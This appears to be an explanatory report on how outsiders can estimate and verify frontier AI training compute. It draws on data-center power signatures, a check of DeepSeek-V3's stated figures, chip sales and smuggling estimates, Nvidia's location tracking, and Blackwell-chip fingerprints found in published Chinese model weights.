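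Turbine counts are about to become even less informative, because the size of a site's power supply reveals little about its computers once the supply far exceeds what they can use. On November 29 Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, would bring almost 1 GW more. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had given no figure or date. Two days later Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live.

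### What a power reading adds

These megawatt figures all describe capacity. A continuous record of the power a site draws would show how much of that capacity it uses, and when. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If every chip there worked on one training run for 100 days at 30% of its top 8-bit speed, the run would use about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If a meter showed that the computers had drawn almost no power for 40 of those days, the most the run could have used at that speed would fall to 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

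The level of power draw is a poorer guide to utilization. A chip can draw close to its maximum power while doing little useful arithmetic, and some operators run throwaway calculations to keep a site's power draw steady. Outsiders can therefore tell from a high reading that the machines are busy, but not how much training they are doing.

Nobody has published a continuous power record for either Colossus site. The thermal images show only single moments. SELC also points to a study, reported by *Time* in August 2025, that used NASA data and found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, after xAI arrived. That evidence covers months, but a 3% rise across a city is hard to attribute to one site and even harder to convert into megawatts.

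### How training differs from serving users

Power readings might also reveal what kind of work the machines are doing. In training, thousands of chips work in lockstep. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data, then all of them exchange results and update the model before any can start the next batch. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how this affects the power supply. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute, and their draw can fall almost to the idle level while they communicate. Because they do this together, the power draw of the whole site can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts. In a large training job that the researchers measured, most of the swinging happened at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from once every five seconds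 to three times a second.

Serving users doesn't require this coordination. Scher and Thiergart explain that separate batches of requests don't have to wait for one another, so fluctuations in different machines' power use largely cancel out. They contrast this with Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which caused sudden fluctuations of tens of megawatts. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise finds that serving doesn't create patterns like those of training. Power use from serving would also likely rise and fall with users' waking hours, while a training run continues through the night.

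Cheerla (2026) reports in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that Dominion, a power company in Virginia, has already detected a rhythm of this kind from outside the building. Dominion found an oscillation of about 0.4 Hz in a year of high-speed grid recordings. Its engineers first thought it was a grid stability problem and traced it to the cycle of a computing workload only after longer analysis. The signal was strong enough to notice but hard to interpret, even for specialists with good instruments.

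In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham propose a way to detect the rhythm automatically. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because one overheated chip or congested cable slows the whole run. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then finds the sequence of frequencies that best fits the pieces, allowing small changes from one piece to the next but penalizing jumps. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. A simpler test for one fixed frequency did almost as well when the rhythm was steady, but detected only 23% of runs when it drifted moderately.

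With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the readings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% over a whole day. They tried it on simulated operators who were hiding their training. The most successful concealment method nearly doubled the computing needed for training, and the test still detected 87% of those runs within a day.

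The program detects a repeating schedule, but large batches of requests processed offline could produce one too, and in that case watching for longer wouldn't help. The data are also synthetic, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The simulated training follows published descriptions of real runs, but the authors built the model of serving themselves and haven't compared it with real power readings. In their simulations, a single training or serving job accounts for 90% of the site's computing load at peak. Colossus 2, however, has three users (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor) and may be running several large jobs at once.

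### What an outside meter would miss

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utilities usually compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Such data would show if a site stood idle for a week, but averaging would hide the regular rise and fall in power use during training. The utility also owns the data, so the public sees only what the utility chooses or has to release.

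On-site generation hides more of a data center's power use. While Colossus 2 ran mainly on the turbines at Southaven, records of its grid use would have missed most of its consumption. Switching to backup power can also make busy computers look idle. In July 2026, about 3,800 MW of load switched to backup supply after a fault on the grid run by PJM, which serves much of the eastern United States. Demand on the grid fell sharply, although the computers may have kept working. Cheerla notes that readings from a grid recorder don't always show whether a data center has switched to backup or reduced its computing.

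Cleanview counts 119 of Tesla's large Megapack batteries at Colossus 1. Canary Media counted 720 at Colossus 2 in a satellite image from July 2026, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). Batteries let a site store electricity when demand is low and stop drawing from the grid for a few hours when supplies are short. They can also absorb the fast swings in power demand during training, though the company hasn't published specifications that would show whether these do.

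Operators have reasons other than secrecy to smooth out those power swings. A large load that pulses at the wrong frequency can damage generators, and some utilities now set limits. Southern Company limits a data center's swings to 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz, the range that contains most of the training signal. Colossus 2 is in another utility's area, but for a site that big, 10 MW would be about 1% of IT power. *EasyRider* (2026) presents a power supply for server racks that uses batteries and other components to turn a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company already uses for the same purpose. As the industry smooths its power use, the signal that outsiders would look for gets weaker.

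*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and serving could become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work converge. Reinforcement learning is one likely reason, because the model generates huge numbers of answers during training, and the chips do that in much the same way as when they answer customers.

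## DeepSeek-V3's stated training compute and the supply of chips

Satellite images and power records describe a data center, which could be used to train many different models. For DeepSeek-V3, outsiders had figures about the model itself. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the model's weights and a report that gave the number of training tokens, the chip-hours and a cost of about $5.6 million. The cost seemed so low for a model of that quality that people began to argue over whether the figures were true and how many chips DeepSeek had.

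### Checking the stated figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The report gives the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

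The parameter formula gives the compute that this training required:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours come to about 10^10 chip-seconds, so the average speed of each chip was

(3.3 × 10^24) / 10^10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second

That is a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its top speed with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and more precise numbers, so the right comparison is somewhere between the two. A third is normal for a large run and a sixth is low, but a mixture-of-experts model has to send a lot of data between machines, which is the H800's weak point.

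DeepSeek's claim would have failed this check if the reported figure had been below about 460,000 chip-hours, because the chips would have had to exceed their 8-bit top speed. But a wide range of figures, from about 0.8 million to 4.6 million chip-hours, would have looked reasonable, using the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give for utilization and allowing for either number format.

So the claim is plausible, but the check doesn't verify it. Anyone can read the parameter counts from the published files, but the token count and hours come only from DeepSeek. If the model had trained on twice as many tokens in the same time, the chips would have averaged a third of their 8-bit top speed, which is also believable. If the real token count and hours were both double the stated figures, the speed per chip would be the same.

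Other numbers in the report are also consistent with each other. DeepSeek says pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days and 2.664 million chip-hours, which matches the stated pre-training total. Because all of these numbers come from DeepSeek, their agreement shows little more than that the company's arithmetic is correct.

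A rival lab can check a little more, because the report describes the model's design in detail. The lab could train a similar model on similar chips and measure how many tokens it processes per hour. Matching DeepSeek's reported speed would show that the speed is achievable, but not how long DeepSeek's chips ran.

The check is more useful to someone who accepts the stated chip-hours. To reach the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP in those hours, the chips would have needed to average half their top 8-bit speed, which is unlikely when the connections between them are slow. If the hours are right, DeepSeek-V3 was therefore probably below the threshold. Anyone who doubts the hours needs separate evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had and how it used them.

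### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 by assuming that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.576 million. This consists of $5.328 million for pre-training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for post-training. DeepSeek states that the total covers the official training and excludes earlier research and test runs.

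DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from one of the company's R1 models during post-training. The stated compute probably also excludes the training of that R1 model, since the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are unlikely to cover it.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) object to headlines that treated the $5.6 million figure as the full cost of the model. One component, which reduces the memory the model needs when it answers users, took a team several months to develop. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that running them costs another $944 million. Those estimates are compatible with a $5.6 million training run, because a single run uses the servers for only a small part of their working life.

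An outside estimate based on DeepSeek's chips or electricity use would include the test runs, so it could be far higher than the company's figure even if both were correct.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

In January 2025 some people claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the versions made for China, but that only about 10,000 were H100s and about 10,000 were H800s. DeepSeek had also ordered many H20s, a weaker chip and the only one of the three that Nvidia could still sell to Chinese developers. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before the export controls.

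The H100s are the most sensitive item on this list, because Nvidia made the H800 to sell in China instead of the H100. The list accounts for only 20,000 of the 50,000 chips. The rest are presumably H20s, but Patel and colleagues don't make clear how many had arrived. They refer readers to a separate SemiAnalysis product for the detailed analysis, which makes their estimate hard for other outsiders to check.

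They also note that the R1 paper didn't give the compute used, and argue that a figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek's public story suggested. The omission is weak evidence, because most leading developers now don't publish their compute figures, however many chips they have.

Even if the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, it doesn't contradict the technical report, which gives the size of one cluster. DeepSeek and High-Flyer share their chips, keep them in several places and use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could have handled nearly ten runs like DeepSeek-V3's at once, or one much larger run. A chip count would have refuted the company's account only if it had been below 2,048.

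Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which no chip count could confirm.

### From company accounts to owners

To count chips, outsiders start with the companies that sell them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and media reports among its sources. Dividing revenue by an average price gives a rough number of chips, but the average depends on an estimate of how sales split between expensive and cheaper models.

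Analysts then assign the chips to buyers, which is easiest for the biggest ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Almost 4 million of those (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) come from chips Google designed itself.

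*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in a single category for China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

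That gap would be serious for a treaty that tried to account for every chip. The totals are too coarse to help resolve the DeepSeek dispute, because they don't divide China's chips among Chinese companies, and the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using are far fewer than the rounding error in "15.7 million".

### Customs records and court cases

Sales figures show who bought a chip first, but the buyer may pass it on. Customs records can help trace later transfers because two countries record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit.

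An unusual jump in trade is even harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached about $1.9 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware suggested that Malaysia might be building up its own AI data centers or that the systems might be passing through on their way to China, and both could be true.

Court cases and investigative journalism cover fewer chips but in more detail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips with the computing capacity of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that capacity.

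In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that forwarded servers to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although other passages suggest that most of the servers went there.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 chips allegedly diverted are the difference between those figures. Nobody has publicly traced all 50,000 to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

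C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, also looked for diverted chips in government records and trade data (C4ADS, 2026). The group considers its count almost certainly too low, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody detected

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing capacity at the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the interval.

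Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts from the known cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales them up for cases that never came to light. The scaling depends on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. It had little direct evidence for this rate and drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

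The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found a similar number. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each one's yearly sales, usually between 204 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers.

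The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases and about 700,000 from the market. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, which is why the combined interval is narrower than either original. It may be a little too narrow, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and the two methods could share some errors.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published a similar estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended it to 2025.

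| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its market estimate on the CNAS method. All three estimates support the conclusion that chips are being smuggled on a large scale, but they can't show whether a particular developer has smuggled chips.

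### What the manufacturer can see

Nvidia knows more about its chips than any analyst, but for a long time it denied that smugglers were getting them into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them.

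Huang's testimony also showed how little a seller may know about a chip after the sale. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said this was because, during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, Nvidia got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Two days before he testified, in a closed interview with House members, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped, according to the Republican majority's summary, cited in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

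Nvidia had tightened its checks shortly before the hearings. On November 30, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) explains that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. Nvidia will also send inspectors to the sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

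The software infers a chip's location from data the server sends and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within a few milliseconds can't be in Beijing. A slow response is less informative, since a busy network can also cause a delay.

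Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, around half a percent of the world's 20.2 million. The new requirement will raise that number, but it applies to companies that deal openly with Nvidia. Chips that have already been smuggled are the least likely to run the software. Inspections also have limits. A broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI lists it among the diversion cases.

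The tool would measure where certain chips are, which someone trying to verify training must otherwise estimate. But the measurements would belong to Nvidia and the US government, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing or for whom.

### Renting chips abroad

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and that its figures track only ownership. DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure as the cost of renting chips. At that price, a company that owned no chips could have paid for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

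If a developer can rent chips, its own stock doesn't set an upper limit on its training compute. The rented chips appear in the records under someone else's name, possibly in another country. SemiAnalysis's estimate covers chips that DeepSeek has "access to", which may include rented ones, although Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers.

A trained model is much easier to move across a border than the chips used to train it. In March 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. No chips would have entered China, so neither customs records nor a perfect count of smuggled chips would have revealed the training.

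Developers can also combine the two routes. The US government says Moonshot, another Chinese developer, bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

Until recently, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. To comply, cloud companies will need to know who ultimately owns their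 customers. That could let regulators link chips to users, which they can't do from sales data, although the public would not necessarily see this information.

For now, nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount within rough bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud providers own and allows for what American labs rent. Even the lower bound is slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

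## Traces of Nvidia Blackwell chips in published Chinese models

A model's published weights can show what kind of chip its developer used, even if the developer rented chips abroad that customs records and chip counts would miss. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, studied such traces for Unemployment Labs. His *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on November 12, 2026, reports that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US license for export to China. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the previous generation.

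### How a chip leaves a trace

Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. Software calculates these values, which look random, from a single number called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

The type of chip also affects the result. As Owen explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026), a chip fills billions of weights quickly by splitting the work among many threads, and a chip with more processing units uses more threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed, and the threads take turns placing them. The first of four threads would fill positions 1, 5 and 9, while the first of three would fill positions 1, 4 and 7, so most of the same numbers would land in different places.

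DePue studied this effect in PyTorch, a popular software package for building neural networks. For a large enough job, PyTorch uses 270,336 threads on the H100 and the other Hopper chips in the study, which each have 132 processing units. Among Blackwell chips, it uses 303,104 threads on the B200 and B300, which have 148 units, and 311,296 on the GB200 and GB300, which have 152.

Training overwrites most of the starting values but leaves a few almost untouched, such as those of any weights reserved for words that never appear in the training data. The other weights keep only a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. DePue searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced what remained of the starting values, then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights held back from the search.

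### Which models match

| Developer | Hopper match | Blackwell match, B200 or B300 | Blackwell match, GB200 or GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | None | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | None |
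| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | None | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The six Blackwell models probably come from only five separate training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be K3 with more post-training.

Other Chinese developers don't seem to have switched to Blackwell. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on another kind of specialized AI chip, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in the model's weights.

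The method can't settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek had a large stock of H100s, because the main H100 model, the H200 and the H800 all have 132 processing units and leave the same trace. DeepSeek-V3's weights are consistent with the company's statement that it used H800s, but they are equally consistent with training on H100s.

### Checking for false matches

DePue's search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, and with so many attempts some will fit rather well by luck. Unemployment Labs measures the fit in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a match exceeds ordinary random variation. If chance matches follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts should reach roughly

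√(2 × ln N) = √(2 × ln(6 × 10^12)) ≈ 7.7 sigma

Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8. The best match for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reaches 20 sigma. Luck can't plausibly explain these results, but a systematic mistake could, for example if other hardware or software produced the same pattern.

DePue checked for such mistakes by running the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. One of the most useful controls is Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia states in its technical report that it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model's weights show the same 152-unit layout as Kimi K3's. But 24 models is a small sample. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

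DePue also generated starting values on real chips. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values with a correlation above 0.99. Of those rows, 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. In Kimi K3, only 13 rows survived, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

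Exact matches on this scale are more convincing than the sigma figures, because they don't depend on an assumption about how chance matches behave. DePue confirmed only these two models on physical chips. The evidence for the other four comes from the search and the controls, although K3.1-Pro shares a seed with K3, which links the two closely.

Unemployment Labs identified one other chip that could produce the same layouts. An operator can configure AMD's MI300X to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that the chip then places the numbers in the same positions. But AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes get slightly different results from the same calculation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values where the two chips' results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none.

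The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers it very unlikely that those models used AMD chips, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Whether the chips were Nvidia's or AMD's also matters less for policy because the United States restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China too.

### From starting values to training

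The matches show which kind of chip created a model's starting values, but they don't directly reveal which chips trained it, because a developer can create the values on one machine and train the model on another.

Blackwell chips still likely did at least some of the training. Creating a model's starting values is a tiny part of the work, and a company with access to faster chips would hardly use them for that alone. In all 24 controls, the traces matched the hardware that developers said they had used, which also suggests that developers normally start and train a model on the same kind of chip. However, those developers were open about their hardware, and a company with only a few restricted chips might divide the work differently.

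Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot published six weeks before K3, shows that one model can carry traces of two chip generations. Moonshot built it on weights from the Hopper era, but a small part of the model matches Blackwell chips, either the B200 or B300. Someone who examined only the older weights would classify the whole model as Hopper. A developer could also train an old model for months more on Blackwell chips, and most of its weights would still originate in the old model.

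DeepSeek might also have trained V4 on chips from more than one supplier. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips but hasn't said so in its documentation. DeepSeek might have started V4 on Blackwell and done part of the training on Ascend, which would leave the same trace.

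News coverage often left out this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* describes strong evidence that the developers used Blackwell chips for training. Owen points out that TechCrunch also wrote about training, while the study itself presents training as an inferred conclusion.

### How many chips the runs needed

Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of the training runs. It calculated each model's training compute with the parameter formula, then worked out how many Blackwell chips that would take at 35% utilization. For most models, it assumed training took two to three months.

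| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500 to 600 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100 to 1,650 | 400 to 6,500 |

The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek reported 2,048. The match is good, but it is a single case, and DeepSeek had published its figure long before the calculation was made.

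These numbers are much less reliable than the matches. The top of each range is at least eight times the bottom, and Owen notes that the study reports little confidence in them. They also seem to have changed between versions. Antipov, writing four days after publication, gives about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 12,000 for all five runs, whereas the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250.

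The calculation assumes that each developer trained its model on the kind of chip that created the starting values, so it isn't evidence that they did. The cost estimate also assumes that the developers bought their chips. Unemployment Labs calculates that the chips for all five runs would cost more than half a billion dollars at roughly $70,000 each, but a developer that rented them for a few months would have paid far less.

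Someone estimating training compute with the hardware formula can get the type of chip, and therefore its top speed, from the trace. They still need other sources for the number of chips, the training time and the utilization.

### Earlier allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot

US officials and journalists had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips, without publishing technical evidence. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips taken apart overseas and brought into China. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment at the time, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it.

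In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips.

White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a more detailed accusation against Moonshot in July. He said the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, Ferreira reports. Kratsios cited US intelligence sources, which outsiders can't examine.

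DePue's results let outsiders check part of these claims. Kratsios named a specific chip, so his account of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 would have looked doubtful if the model's weights had matched Hopper or the 148-unit layout of the B200 and B300. They instead matched the layout that the GB300 shares with the GB200. This is a fairly modest test, because there are only two Blackwell layouts and a vague or partly mistaken tip could easily have passed it.

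The official specified only the Blackwell generation in the claim about DeepSeek, and both V4 models match it. The trace doesn't support The Information's more serious claim that the chips were smuggled. The study may be the first public evidence of Blackwell use by MiniMax and Ant Group, which were not part of those accusations.

### Where the chips were and who owned them

A Blackwell chip places the same numbers in the same positions whether it is in Shenzhen or Malaysia, and whether the developer bought it, rented it or had it smuggled. A match therefore gives no evidence about where the chip was or how the developer got access to it.

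Other evidence makes both smuggling and renting plausible. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. But Chinese companies could also have rented Blackwell chips abroad without importing any.

Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported a US license for exporting these chips to China. If the chips were in China, the lack of a license would suggest that somebody broke the law, though not necessarily the developer. If they were in another country, there might have been no violation. Ferreira reports that renting the chips in Thailand was apparently legal and that the US Commerce Department was investigating. To reach a conclusion, investigators would need shipping records, rental contracts or chip serial numbers, none of which are in the weights.

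All six models came out before the US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on November 19. There will be fewer lawful explanations for a Blackwell match in later models. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans because of the new US restrictions.

The trace does not show when a model was trained. A developer could have started training a model lawfully on rented chips in October and published it the following spring, and its weights would look the same as those of a model started after the rule changed.

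### Replies and replication

Nvidia and the four Chinese developers don't appear to have replied publicly to the study. Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment came almost a year earlier and was about the smuggling report, not DePue's findings.

No independent replication appears to be public either. Antipov noted in mid-November that nobody had yet confirmed all of the study's conclusions, and the press coverage mostly summarizes the findings without testing them. The study was only a few weeks old in early December, and this lack of testing is a reason for some caution, especially about the four models that DePue didn't confirm on physical chips.

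The study is at least unusually easy to check. DePue published the code and samples of the weights, and anyone can download the complete models from their developers. A skeptic with access to a B300 could try to reproduce the DeepSeek-V4-Flash rows without trusting DePue, Nvidia or DeepSeek. DePue used to work at OpenAI, which competes with all four companies, but this is less of a concern because the evidence is public. By comparison, outsiders can't repeat SemiAnalysis's count of DeepSeek's chips or inspect the intelligence behind Kratsios's statement.

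A successful replication would confirm which chips created the starting values, but it wouldn't strengthen the inference about training, because anyone repeating the tests would examine the same traces.

### How long the method will keep working

The US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips, but V4, published about two months later, still contained the trace. DeepSeek may not have known about it or may not have cared, or the official may have been thinking of other indicators.

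Developers now know about these traces, so a company that wants to keep its hardware secret will probably take more care with its next model. But developers can't change the copies of older models that people have already downloaded, so others will still be able to check DePue's results for those models.

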